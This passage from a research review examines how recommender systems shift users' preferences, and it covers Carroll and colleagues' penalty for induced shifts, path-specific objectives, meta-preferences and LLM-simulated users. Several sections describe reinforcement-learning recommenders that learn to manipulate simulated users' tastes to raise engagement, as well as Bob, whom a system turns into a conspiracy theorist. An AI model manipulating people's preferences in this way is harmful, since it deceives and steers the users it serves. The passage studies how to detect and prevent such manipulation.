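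Learning algorithms can find the second method. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) shows that Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, can learn a policy that exploits its effect on simulated users' tastes. Under biased assimilation, repeating one mildly liked item is enough to shift a user's tastes. Dean and Morgenstern show that the recommender needn't know at first which items the user likes. It can repeat one item for a while, switch to a contrasting one if the user's ratings are negative on balance, and then keep to its choice. Even with noisy ratings, its total shortfall from perfect ratings grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

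### Three yardsticks

Suppose a recommender shows a political commentary, at (0, 1.8), four times to the user who started at (1, 0.5). Under the attraction rule with a step size of 0.2, her preferences move to about (0.41, 1.27). Whether the recommender should now show her the commentary again or the match report, at (1, 0), depends on whether the two items are scored using her original preferences or her new ones.

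| Preferences used for scoring | Match report | Commentary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her current ones, (0.41, 1.27) | 0.41 | 2.28 |
| Her initial ones, (1, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Those she would have had under random recommendations, (0.70, 0.74) | 0.70 | 1.33 |

The commentary scores much higher than the match report under her current preferences, but only because the recommender has kept showing it. The match report scores slightly higher under her initial preferences. The last row uses the preferences she would have had, on average, if the recommender had picked between the two items at random. The commentary scores higher there too, but by a smaller margin than under her current preferences.

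Scoring a recommender by the user's current preferences treats any change in them as acceptable. Scoring by her initial preferences gives no credit for serving new tastes, even those she would have acquired anyway. A third method gives credit for serving those tastes by using the preferences she would have had under a different policy, but this requires estimating how that policy would have changed her preferences.

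### Forecasting preferences under an untried policy

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating all three scores before a recommender goes live. In their model, the user has an internal state z, which includes her preference vector u and may include her beliefs about what the platform will show her. Her next state depends on her present state and the list she sees. The platform observes only the lists and her choices. Statisticians call this a non-homogeneous hidden Markov model. It is hidden because nobody observes z, and non-homogeneous because the probabilities of moving between states vary with the lists.

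If the platform knew the update rule, it could calculate the probability of each possible preference vector exactly. Since it doesn't, Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the calculation. The network reads the history of lists and choices and outputs a probability for each preference vector the user might have in the next round. The choice model then turns these into a prediction of what she will pick:

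P(x | history, list) = Σ P(x | u, list) · P(u | history), with the sum running over the possible vectors u.

For example, the network might give a 60% chance to (1, 0.5) and a 40% chance to (0.5, 1). If the user must choose between the match report and the political interview, she picks the interview 38% of the time with the first vector and 62% with the second, so the predicted chance that she picks it is 48%. Training adjusts the network until such predictions match the choices in the data, which don't include users' true preferences.

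To forecast what an untried policy would do, the researchers use that policy to produce a list, draw a choice from the network's prediction, and add both to the history. They repeat this for as many rounds as they need and average the results over many runs.

All of this depends on the choice model, which Carroll and colleagues assume is known. In their simulation, the network estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation with the true update rule, even when they gave it a somewhat inaccurate choice model. Less accurate choice models also predicted held-out choices less well, so a platform could choose between models by comparing their prediction errors. But this wouldn't help it distinguish between explanations that predict the same choices, such as a user developing a new taste or discovering one they already had.

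Such a forecast also starts from users whom the platform has already influenced, a problem shared by the experiments with counterfactual bots. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to estimate a user's preferences at the start of her recorded history from her later choices. They can then simulate what she would like today if she had used a different recommender from that point on. This method doesn't account for influences from before the platform's records began.

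### Simulated users with an incentive built in

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences. Each preference is a direction on a circle, and all the users start near 130°. The rule for updating preferences comes from a theory of chosen preferences by Bernheim and co-authors, in which people adopt preferences that are convenient. Each user weighs the enjoyment she expects from future lists, based on those she has seen, against what her present preferences favour. For example, a user who sees mostly politics will find it convenient to like politics.

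The simulation makes users more predictable in two regions of the circle, around 80° and 270°. The probability that a user picks an item is proportional to exp(β·x·u), where β is 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. If half of a list matches the user's taste exactly and half is at right angles to it, she picks a matching item 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% when β is 4. A recommender can therefore do better with a user at 270°. But an item at 270° scores −0.77 under her initial preferences, so she would originally have disliked it.

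Carroll and colleagues collected 10,000 histories of ten rounds each under a mixture of policies. They trained the network on 7,500 of them and checked it on the rest. They then trained two types of recommender, a short-sighted one that considers only the immediate response and one that uses reinforcement learning to seek the highest total reward over many rounds. In each round, the recommender chose among six types of list.

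They trained each type with and without a penalty for shifting preferences. The penalised version maximises the sum, over all the items x that the user picks, of

x·u(t) + ν₁·x·u(0) + ν₂·x·u_random(t),

where u_random(t) is the preference vector she would have had by then under random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ were both 1. The objective rewards items that suit all three versions of the user, so moving her somewhere her other selves would dislike costs the recommender two of its three sources of reward.

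These are the average totals over 1,000 simulated runs:

| Scored by | Short-sighted | Reinforcement learning | Short-sighted, penalised | Reinforcement learning, penalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

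A platform that looked only at engagement would choose unpenalised reinforcement learning, which comes first by current preferences and last by the other two measures. Its score of −0.08 means that, by their original preferences, users would have been close to indifferent overall to what they consumed. The short-sighted recommender moved users' preferences in the same direction, though much less, so looking only one round ahead did not prevent the shift.

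The penalty cut the reinforcement learning policy's engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. This is lower than the engagement of even the short-sighted recommender without a penalty, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight. The penalised policies were trained to maximise the sum, so their higher sum is not independent evidence that the penalty works.

The penalised policy also scored higher by users' initial preferences (6.21) than by the preferences they had when they received the items (5.28). A person whose tastes had changed for reasons she was happy with might find such a recommender out of date.

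### When the platform has to estimate the scores

For the figures above, Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders on the true simulated users and scored them with the true update rule. A real platform would have to use the learned network for both training and scoring. When the researchers did this, the penalised policy still scored higher, with an estimated sum of 15.15 against 7.17 for the unpenalised one.

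But the true sum for the unpenalised policy was only 3.36, less than half of the estimate. Most of the error was in one component, the score by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations. The network's estimate of this score was 1.48, but the true value was −1.83. For the penalised policy, the estimated sum was nearly right, at 15.15 against a true 15.52. The method was much less accurate for the policy it was supposed to detect. One likely reason is that this policy takes users to preferences that are rare in the training histories. The ranking was still correct, but if the platform had rejected every policy with an estimated sum below 5, it would have accepted this one.

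Carroll and colleagues say they chose the set-up so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, so the size of the shifts is not evidence of what happens on real platforms. Curmei and colleagues also object that the paper doesn't discuss whether the theory of convenient preferences is relevant to recommendation.

The result still shows that a recommender can get high engagement while manipulating its users. The scores in the table were computed from known preferences, so measuring engagement more accurately would not have changed the ranking. The result also shows that, in at least one case, a platform can detect a shift in preferences caused by the recommender from the lists users saw and the choices they made, if it has a reasonably accurate choice model and varied data.

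### Removing the incentive

A designer can try to remove the reward for causing preference shifts instead of penalising the shifts. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) scores a recommender by the clicks it would have received if the user's preferences had followed a baseline path, so making her easier to please does not raise the score. In the general method, the baseline can start from her present preferences at each decision, so the recommender can respond if an election makes her more interested in politics.

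They tested this in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. One baseline held preferences at their initial values, another slightly strengthened each user's favourite topic at every step, and the third followed how preferences change under random recommendations. All three slowed preference drift by a similar amount, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Accurate recommendations repeat the topics a user likes, and in this simulation the repetition makes the user like them more. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

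Removing a recommender's incentive to change users' preferences is enough only if the unintended effects of its recommendations are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and say it is hard to prove. They suggest that political preferences may meet it, because many influences already push people in different directions. That seems optimistic for a recommender that controls much of what a person sees.

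In a related proposal, Everitt and co-authors score recommendations by the clicks that a model of the user's original opinion predicts. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that if designers fit this model to past clicks, the way people react to recommended content has already influenced its predictions. The system may then still have an incentive to influence users, even though the model stays fixed while the system runs.

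### Higher engagement and more diversity

A platform that monitors diversity as well as engagement can still miss harmful shifts in preferences, as it would with the policy that Curmei and colleagues designed to move preferences. They measure engagement by the average rating and diversity by the entropy of the items consumed, which is highest when consumption is spread evenly over the catalogue. For a user with fixed preferences, a softmax policy gives the most diversity possible for any given level of engagement.

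Their alternative, which they call persistent softmax, uses the same weights but shows item v only if

v·(û(t) − û(t−1)) > 0,

where û is the recommender's estimate of the user's preferences. In other words, it shows only items that lie in the direction in which her preferences have just been moving. With fixed preferences, this restriction excludes items for no benefit, and the policy does worse than softmax. Under attraction with a step size of 0.1, it beats softmax on both measures by pushing her preferences around the catalogue in a circle.

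A narrower choice at each moment can produce a more varied history. Suppose a recommender shifts a user's preferences to a different subject each month, and she spends that month absorbed in it. Her ratings are high all year, and by December her consumption is spread evenly over twelve subjects. Her ratings and the variety of her consumption have both improved, although she had little say in what she came to like or consume.

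Either of the other two measures would reveal the problem with this policy. The items are scattered around zero, so the ones she consumes on a full circle score close to zero on average by her initial preferences. Her preferences would have stayed near zero under random recommendations, so the score by those preferences is also low.

### Calibration to an old history

Real platforms don't have a record of a user's initial preferences and often use her history instead. A recommendation list is calibrated if its mix of categories matches the mix in her history. *Beyond Static Calibration* (Lin, Mansoury and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reader who spent seven years on spy thrillers, then a year mostly on historical novels and two years on science fiction. If she read at a steady pace, a calibrated list would be 70% thrillers, although she stopped reading them three years ago.

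Their measure of miscalibration is

Σ p(c)·log(p(c)/q(c)),

where p(c) is the share of category c in her history and q(c) its share in the recommendations. Zero is a perfect match. With natural logarithms, a list of 10% thrillers, 30% historical novels and 60% science fiction scores 1.03 against her ten-year history, compared with zero for the list that is mostly thrillers. Against the last three years alone, the scores are 0.11 and 1.20, so the ranking reverses.

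Lin and colleagues trained recommenders on histories of different lengths. On data from the short-video app Kuaishou, calibration and accuracy were both best with only the last five days of history. On data from the book site GoodReads, calibration was best with the last three and a half years, though the differences were smaller and accuracy kept improving with longer histories. The right length evidently varies by platform, and a longer record isn't always a better guide to what people want now.

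But a shorter history brings back the original problem, because what a user watched over the last five days depends partly on what the app recommended during those days. If the recommender has pushed her towards politics, a list calibrated to those five days will contain more politics and count as a faithful reflection of her taste. The full history is less affected by recent recommendations but includes tastes she no longer has. Neither history separates her own changes in taste from those the recommender caused, so choosing a window can't replace a comparison with another policy.

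### Random recommendation as the natural course

Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare a recommender's users with users who could consider all available content and fully control how their tastes developed. No such users exist, so the paper uses random recommendations as an approximation, which at least removes the recommender's own choices. It calls the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".

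In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) consider the reasoning promising but the execution lacking. One difficulty is that random recommendations depend on the catalogue. In the earlier example, half of the random recommendations were commentaries, and the commentary won by 1.33 to 0.70. If only a tenth of the catalogue had been commentaries, random recommendations would have taken the user to about (0.94, 0.31), and the match report would have won by 0.94 to 0.56. A platform could therefore make a taste for commentary "natural" by adding commentaries to its catalogue.

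Comparing a recommender with no recommender at all avoids this, but it is hard to say what people would do instead. They might search, ask friends or use a rival platform with its own recommender. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that even a well-defined baseline without intervention is inadequate when someone's preferences are already developing harmfully, as in addiction. A recommender that left a gambler exactly as addicted as he would otherwise have been would get a perfect score. They suggest that in education the appropriate comparison might be a human tutor.

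### The risk of freezing people's preferences

Scoring a recommender by users' initial preferences avoids having to choose a baseline policy, but it can trap people in their old views. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. In his natural state, Bob values being shown conspiracy content at −100, but once the system has influenced him, he values each further showing at 100.

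If the system maximises his satisfaction at each moment, three rounds are enough to make influencing him worthwhile, since one loss of 100 is followed by two gains. Scoring by his initial preferences gives the right answer if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracies and, if he changes his mind, influence him back. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same.

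Judging by initial preferences can also reward a change that makes someone miserable. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each:

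| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Can reward making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | Those at the start | Can lock people in |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving that course, and can still reward bad influence |
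| Constrained real-time | Current ones, with no influence on them allowed | May leave little for the system to do |
| Myopic | Current ones, one round ahead | Still allows harmful influence that pays at once |
| Privileged | Those someone has judged correct | Someone has to make that judgement |
| Unambiguous desirability | All those the person could come to have | May allow nothing but inaction |

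A system with a myopic objective has no reason to avoid clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately but reduces trust later. A longer horizon provides that reason, but it can also make other kinds of influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which the system can move a person once, irreversibly, from one set of preferences to another. If the system can get a higher average reward per round after the move than without it, it will make the move when its horizon is long enough. For example, at a gain of 0.5 per round, the system recovers an initial loss of 100 in 200 rounds, which may be no obstacle for a platform that people use every day.

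The last objective in the table is the most cautious. Under it, a policy is acceptable only if every version of the person that the system could produce would consider it at least as good as inaction. The chosen policy must also be one that no other policy can beat for some versions without being worse for others. In Bob's case, only inaction passes, because his natural self objects to any conspiracy content. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when nothing else passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. This objective seems too strict for an entertainment recommender, since almost any change in taste would displease some version of the user.

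No formula for combining the scores is likely to settle whether a recommender's influence is harmful. Carroll and colleagues observe that the same mathematical structure can describe influence that seems desirable. If Bob hated his first piano lesson and loved every one after it, the numbers could be identical, but many people would approve of the influence.

### What users want to want

Ashton and Franklin would ask the user about her meta-preferences, meaning her preferences about her own preferences, because they argue that only these can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, which they call a guilty pleasure, or dislike exercise and wish she liked it. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms and would like to like them. A recommender that gradually changed his mind with good mushroom recipes would be causing a shift he wants, but all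 three yardsticks could measure it wrongly.

People also care about how their preferences change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), by Franklin, Ashton and co-authors, calls preferences of this kind preference-change preferences. A person may be glad to develop a taste for opera by attending performances, but resent it if a platform instilled the same taste for profit. The final preference vector would be identical, so a measure that compares only the start and end points would give the same result in both cases.

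Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell the user how an item is likely to change her preferences and ask whether she agrees. Film classification similarly warns viewers about content, though not about its lasting effects. The recommender could also tell her what it has inferred, such as a liking for musicals from the 1970s, and let her correct it.

The first suggestion requires forecasts that no platform can yet make reliably for a single item and a single person. Small steps are also a problem for consent. Under attraction, a user might reasonably agree to each recommendation because it changes her preferences so little. But many small steps can replace most of her original preferences, so she would judge the last recommendation by different preferences from those she used to judge the first. To consent to the overall change, she would need to see where the whole series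 was heading.

Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but they acknowledge that a recommender could aim to change them and that nobody knows how easy this would be. Users can also act on their meta-preferences without telling the platform. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite surveys in which people report choosing strategically what to consume when they deal with recommendations. A recommender that treated their restraint as a lack of interest would misread users who had thought carefully about what they wanted.

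### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and propose limits on how much. They compare the preferences θ expected under a policy π with those expected under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ(t)], E_π₀[θ(t)]),

where d is a measure of distance and E denotes an average over the ways events might unfold. A policy is acceptable only if the sum of Δ(t) over all rounds stays within a budget B, and if Δ(t) never exceeds a cap, δ_max.

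This is one of five constraints Kanwal and Tran propose. Another requires that the user, looking back with her final preferences, would not prefer a readily available alternative to what happened. On its own, this constraint would encourage the system to shape her preferences so that she approves, which is also the weakness of the final-preference objective. The influence limits restrict how far the system can do this. Kanwal and Tran leave B, δ_max, the distance measure and the baseline for others to choose, and say that each choice involves a value judgement.

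Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but it applies to Δ(t), the whole gap that has opened up by round t. The cap therefore limits how far the user can end up from the baseline, and a policy could move her that full distance in a single round. To limit speed, the cap would have to apply to the change in the gap from one round to the next.

The budget has a similar problem, because it counts a lasting shift again in every round. A recommender that shifted a user's preferences by 0.1 in the first round and then left them there would use 5 units of the budget over 50 rounds. One that shifted them by 1 for three rounds and then let them return would use only 3. There may be good reasons to treat lasting changes as worse, but the sum doesn't measure the total amount of change, which is what Kanwal and Tran say it measures.

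More seriously, the formula averages preferences before measuring the distance between them. In the news model of Rossi and colleagues, a neutral reader ends up at 0.45 or −0.45 with equal probability, while random articles would leave her at zero on average. Her expected opinion is zero under both policies, so Δ(t) is zero and the recommender passes with any budget, even though it always moves her almost halfway to one end of the scale. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome before averaging would reveal the shift.

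## Simulated users built from language models

The scores and limits in the previous section all depend on comparing preference vectors. Some newer simulations use a language model as the user, so they have no preference vector. The researcher describes a person in words, gives the model a list of recommendations and asks what that person would pick. Researchers call these simulated users "agents."

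### A profile, a memory and a choice

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example of the design. Before the simulation starts, a language model turns a real customer's purchase history into a first-person profile of her interests, habits and motives. In each cycle, the recommender offers her five products. The simulator puts the profile, her picks from the last five cycles and descriptions of the five products into one prompt, and the model chooses one product and gives a reason. Every five cycles, in a step called reflection, the model summarises her whole history and rewrites the profile, keeping the original as an anchor.

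Our user's profile might begin as "I follow football closely and take some interest in politics." If she picks three political interviews in five cycles, those picks appear in her next prompt. The next reflection might add "I increasingly enjoy political interviews."

Here the profile and memory replace the vector u, and the language model serves as the choice model. Preferences can drift through the memory after every pick and through the profile at every reflection, but no formula specifies how far. If the word "increasingly" raises her chance of picking politics from 40% to 50%, the size of that increase depends on the model's weights, and another model might raise it to 70%. There is no step size γ to halve and nobody has set the strength of the anchor, so a researcher can only run the agent and measure how far its preferences move.

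Not every agent has all of these parts. *Temporal-Aware User Behaviour Simulation with Large Language Models for Recommender Systems* (Wanyan, Hettiachchi and Ma, 2025) notes that most existing approaches use static profiles, and reports that updating the profile brings agents closer to real behaviour. An agent with a static profile can still drift through its memory, but without a memory it is a fixed-preference user.

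Settings written in a prompt are also hard to keep separate, whereas *RecSim NG* or T-RECS can store patience and taste as different numbers. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) shows that a prompted trait meant only to control how long an agent browses can also change what it likes, which distorts any evaluation based on the agent's satisfaction.

### Fifty pages of action and horror

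In *SimUSER*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) tested whether agents come to like what they are shown. Each agent had a memory of a real person's films and a persona inferred from that person's film ratings. The recommender offered only action and horror films. After 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations, 50 agents rated 500 randomly selected films. They tended to rate action and horror higher as the run went on, particularly after 20 pages, and very different genres lower.

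Bougie and Watanabe conclude that their agents can replicate the exposure effect, though they call for further validation on other datasets. The direction of the change matches research on mere exposure. But they report no comparison group of agents that scrolled through 50 pages of mixed films, so some of the change could come from scrolling through and rating films of any kind. The agents also watched films, so the test doesn't separate the effect of watching them from the effect of seeing them listed.

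A simple explanation for the result is the way the simulator retrieves memories. Before an agent makes a decision, the simulator searches the agent's memory for related records and adds the closest matches to the prompt, initially five. After 50 pages, a search about a horror film will probably return the agent's recent judgements of horror films. Language models tend to judge things positively, so many of those judgements may be favourable and push the next rating up. This is still preference drift under the definition used here, but its size would depend on how many records the search returns, a number that has no counterpart in the psychology of exposure.

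In another experiment, the same kind of memory made agents better at predicting real people's film ratings. Their typical error was 0.50 stars after browsing up to 20 pages of ordinary recommendations, compared with 0.58 for agents that hadn't browsed. Bougie and Watanabe describe this as agents refining their preferences. The agents store simulated experience in the same way in both tests, although it counts as learning in one and as a change of taste in the other.

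### Generative and older recommenders

Yang and colleagues used their agents to test whether generative recommenders narrow what people see more than an older kind of recommender does. The older kind gives every product an ID and scores it against the customer's history. A generative recommender represents each product as a short sequence of codes, from coarse to fine, and produces a recommendation one code at a time, much as a language model produces text.

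The simulation ran for 15 cycles with 4,905 agents on office products and 19,412 on toys, retraining the recommender after each cycle. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made all the choices. Overlap in the table is the average similarity between two users' lists. For lists of five, one shared product gives an overlap of 0.11 and two give 0.25. The Gini coefficient is higher when a few products get most of the exposure.

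| Recommender | Final overlap, office | Final overlap, toys | Gini, toys, first to last cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SASRec (older) | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec (older) | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. The office results support this conclusion, but on toys, OneRec finished with the highest overlap of the four recommenders, and both generative recommenders concentrated exposure heavily from the first cycle. Their Gini coefficients rose less, partly because they were already high. The better evidence for the conclusion on toys is the variety of product categories in each user's list, which stayed at about one and a half times its starting level with OneRec.

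Generative recommenders can also narrow in ways these measures don't detect. On office products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of TIGER's recommendations at the start and 87% at the end. TIGER was recommending from far fewer broad groups of products, while still varying the products within them.

The experiment can't show how much of this is due to changes in the agents, because every run let their memory and profile change. A second set of runs with both frozen would show how much those changes contribute. The agents also had to pick one of the five products every time, so they could never refuse a bad list. By the end, an average customer's history held 15 simulated purchases and only about 11 real ones for office products, or 9 for toys. The recommenders were by then learning mostly from purchases simulated by Qwen3-8B, so if its agents resemble one another, the lists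 will too.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't calibrate the agents against real interactions and ran each configuration only once. They offer the results as comparisons under identical conditions, not as estimates of how much real feeds narrow.

### Polarisation with the number of exposures matched

*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100 agents discussing remote work. An agent's opinion is one of 11 phrases, which the simulator converts to numbers from −1 to 1. At each of 200 steps, one agent writes a post and the simulator prompts each recipient for an updated opinion. The prompt includes the recipient's current opinion and stubbornness, the post, and whether the sender is a connection. Agents have no memory of earlier posts, so only their opinions can drift.

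Without recommendations, posts reached only the sender's connections, about five people on average. Two types of recommendation each raised this to about nine, one by adding 200 connections to the network at the start and the other by showing each post to four extra people. The researchers chose the new connections or extra readers either by shared contacts alone or by a score that also favoured similar opinions.

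Polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions, averaged 0.64 at the end of ten runs without recommendations. Recommendations raised it by 0.05 to 0.12, but agents in those runs also read nearly twice as many posts. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues stopped the recommendation runs at the same total number of posts read as in the runs without recommendations, after about 113 steps on average, the increases shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08.

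The remaining effects may be too small to establish with ten runs. In the full-length comparison, the margins of error were about 0.04 for the smallest effect and 0.08 for the largest. If the matched runs varied as much, their effects would be at the limit of detection.

The study also shows how to recover an update rule from a language model. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tested every combination of sender's opinion, recipient's opinion and stubbornness ten times. Agents were most likely to change their opinions when the sender's opinion was 0.4 to 0.6 away from their own, and much less likely when it was at the opposite end of the scale. Depending on the model, a post from the other side pushed recipients further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases. Whatever the post argued, GPT-4.1-mini also moved opinions upwards by an average of 0.022 per post, and DeepSeek moved them downwards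 by 0.029. Agents in the baseline runs received about ten posts each, so this bias could add up to a shift of 0.2 or 0.3 unrelated to recommendation.

The 11 phrases are spaced 0.2 apart, so an agent either keeps its opinion or changes it by at least a tenth of the scale.

On the other hand, these agents respond to things that numerical models leave out. A neutrally worded post in favour of remote work moved agents who disagreed by 0.23 towards the sender. Adding a dismissive sentence about people who disagreed reduced that shift to 0.06. A model that represents a post only by its stance would give the same result for both versions. People may respond less strongly than these agents, however. In the experiments on a copy of YouTube's interface, slanted recommendations shifted real viewers' attitudes by at most about a twentieth of the scale after several videos, whereas one neutral post moved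 the agents by more than a tenth.

### Agents that try to leave a filter bubble

A narrow feed may mean that the recommender has trapped a user, or only that she has narrow tastes. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, try to separate the two by running each agent twice. In one run, the prompt tells the agent to watch some items outside its tastes. In the other, it tells the agent to rely on the recommender. Their measure, Bubble Escape Potential, is

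BEP = categories shown to exploring agents / categories shown to passive agents,

calculated in each round and averaged over all of them. A value near 1 would mean that exploring makes no difference to what the recommender offers.

With 200 agents and eight rounds on MovieLens, the accurate recommender TiCoSeRec scored 1.24 and random recommendation scored 1.35. Among the recommenders tested, the more accurate ones generally scored lower, which Feng and colleagues interpret as a dilemma between accuracy and escape.

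The score for random recommendation is suspicious. A random recommender's choices don't depend on what the user does, so exploring can't change them and the ratio should be 1. It probably differs because Feng and colleagues also gave the exploring agents the highest activity level and the passive ones the lowest. More active agents browse more pages and so see more categories. As in the polarisation study, the comparison needs the same number of exposures on both sides.

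Feng and colleagues also replaced part of each list with random items and found that the score fell slightly, reaching its lowest point at 30% random. They conclude that mild randomness doesn't help. But the score is a ratio, so it can fall even when everyone sees more variety. If exploring agents see ten categories and passive ones see eight, the score is 1.25. If randomness adds two categories to each, the score falls to 1.2.

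*PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of unequal browsing by using two phases of 400 videos on the same account. Its agents were trained on recordings of two real people using short-video apps. An agent behaves like the person in the first phase, then reverses the person's watch times in the second, skipping videos the person would have watched and lingering on those the person would have skipped. The escape score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the categories shown in the two phases, which is 0 if the mix is identical and 1 if nothing overlaps.

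For one person, the score was 0.34 on Bilibili, 0.29 on Douyin and 0.27 on Kuaishou. For the other, it was 0.27, 0.11 and 0.24. Two people are too few to rank the platforms, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how much the mix would have changed if the agent hadn't changed its behaviour. Feeds also change when agents never reverse their behaviour, as on new Bilibili accounts, where the number of categories fell by 20% for one person and 40% for the other over 800 interactions.

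Like the earlier bot experiments, both studies measure how a recommender responds to a user who wants something different, but not whether the recommender would lead her to stop wanting it.

### Audits that keep the agent fixed

An audit of a real platform can avoid the question of realistic drift by keeping its simulated users' preferences fixed. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024. GPT-4o controlled the accounts using 14 personas based on census and political survey data, with 80 accounts per persona. For each post, it chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, and the personas did not change during the audit. The design is the same as in the scripted-account audits, except that a language model replaces the script.

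Within each persona, some accounts displayed a different age, gender or location from the rest. Because the same persona is making the choices, any difference between their feeds is due to the platform's response to that signal. A bias in those choices cancels out of the comparison only if it adds the same amount to every feed. Suppose the true shares of toxic content are 5% for a younger profile and 6% for an older one, but GPT-4o likes angry posts too often. If this adds 3 percentage points to every feed, the audit would find 8% and 9%, and the difference of 1 point would be correct. If it doubles the toxic share instead, the audit would find 10% and 12% and report twice the true difference.

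The displayed age, gender and location had little effect when averaged over all personas. Individual personas did differ. Of 252 estimates, 26 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

Morosini and colleagues also compared X's algorithmic feed with the chronological one. Toxic posts were 39% more common in the algorithmic feed and right-leaning posts 23% more common, while left-leaning posts showed no significant difference. For accounts with left-leaning personas, toxic posts were 80% more common. Morosini and colleagues point out that the language model's bias doesn't cancel out in this comparison, because what the agents like affects what the algorithm later shows them. The instructions also encouraged agents to react to at least one in every five posts, which may be more than many people do.

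### Agreement on one choice and agreement on change

Researchers usually validate agents by checking single choices. In one of Bougie and Watanabe's tests, a real person had watched half of the films, and the agents classified 79% of the films correctly. Feng and colleagues report about 70% for their agents. In *Mirroring Users*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) have a model predict which item in a list the real user picked, and show that training a small model on real feedback raises its accuracy. Most public datasets don't record the lists people saw, so they often have to construct a list around the item the person chose.

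Zhao and colleagues test how well their trained agent predicts the time a person spends watching each video. For one of their two people, the agent's average error was 5.1 seconds, when her median watch time was 5 seconds. For the other, the average error was 19.08 seconds, hardly better than an untrained model's 19.09, although the trained agent did better on a relative measure of error.

Single-choice tests can't detect a wrong update rule. Suppose an agent's score for political videos rises by 0.01 too much after each choice. If the agent would otherwise pick politics half the time, one error changes that probability by a quarter of a percentage point, which is too small for these tests to detect. After 100 choices, the accumulated error raises the probability to 73%. The tests also give the agent the person's real history, whereas in a long simulation its memory fills up with its own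 earlier choices.

| Study | Compared with real people | Change over time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bougie and Watanabe | Choices, ratings and 55 live tests of recommenders | Tracked in agents, without human data |
| Wei and colleagues | Choices from a list | Not tested |
| Feng and colleagues | Choices and the spread of ratings | Not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues | Watch time | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | Not compared | Simulated, without human data |
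| Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues | Not compared | Measured in agents, without human data |
| Morosini and colleagues | Not compared | Prevented by design |

Another kind of evidence is that agents reproduce familiar patterns. *Beyond Static Testbeds* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites brand loyalty and the tendency of popular items to become more popular. This is weak evidence of drift in an agent's preferences, since simulations with fixed preferences can also concentrate consumption on popular items.

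### Too much change, too little and too alike

The closest thing to a direct test is a study of conversations. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) put 2,788 Americans into groups of four. Each person privately rated a statement such as "Euthanasia can be justified" from 1 to 6, exchanged posts and messages with the group, and rated it again. The researchers then gave language-model agents each person's background, first opinion and first post, and had the agents carry on the rest of the discussion.

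Opinions converged more strongly in the groups of agents than in the human groups, and the agents were too sensitive to their peers' opinions. Training on human conversations made the agents behave more like the humans, but their opinions still changed differently. The sessions lasted under half an hour, so even this test did not measure drift over months.

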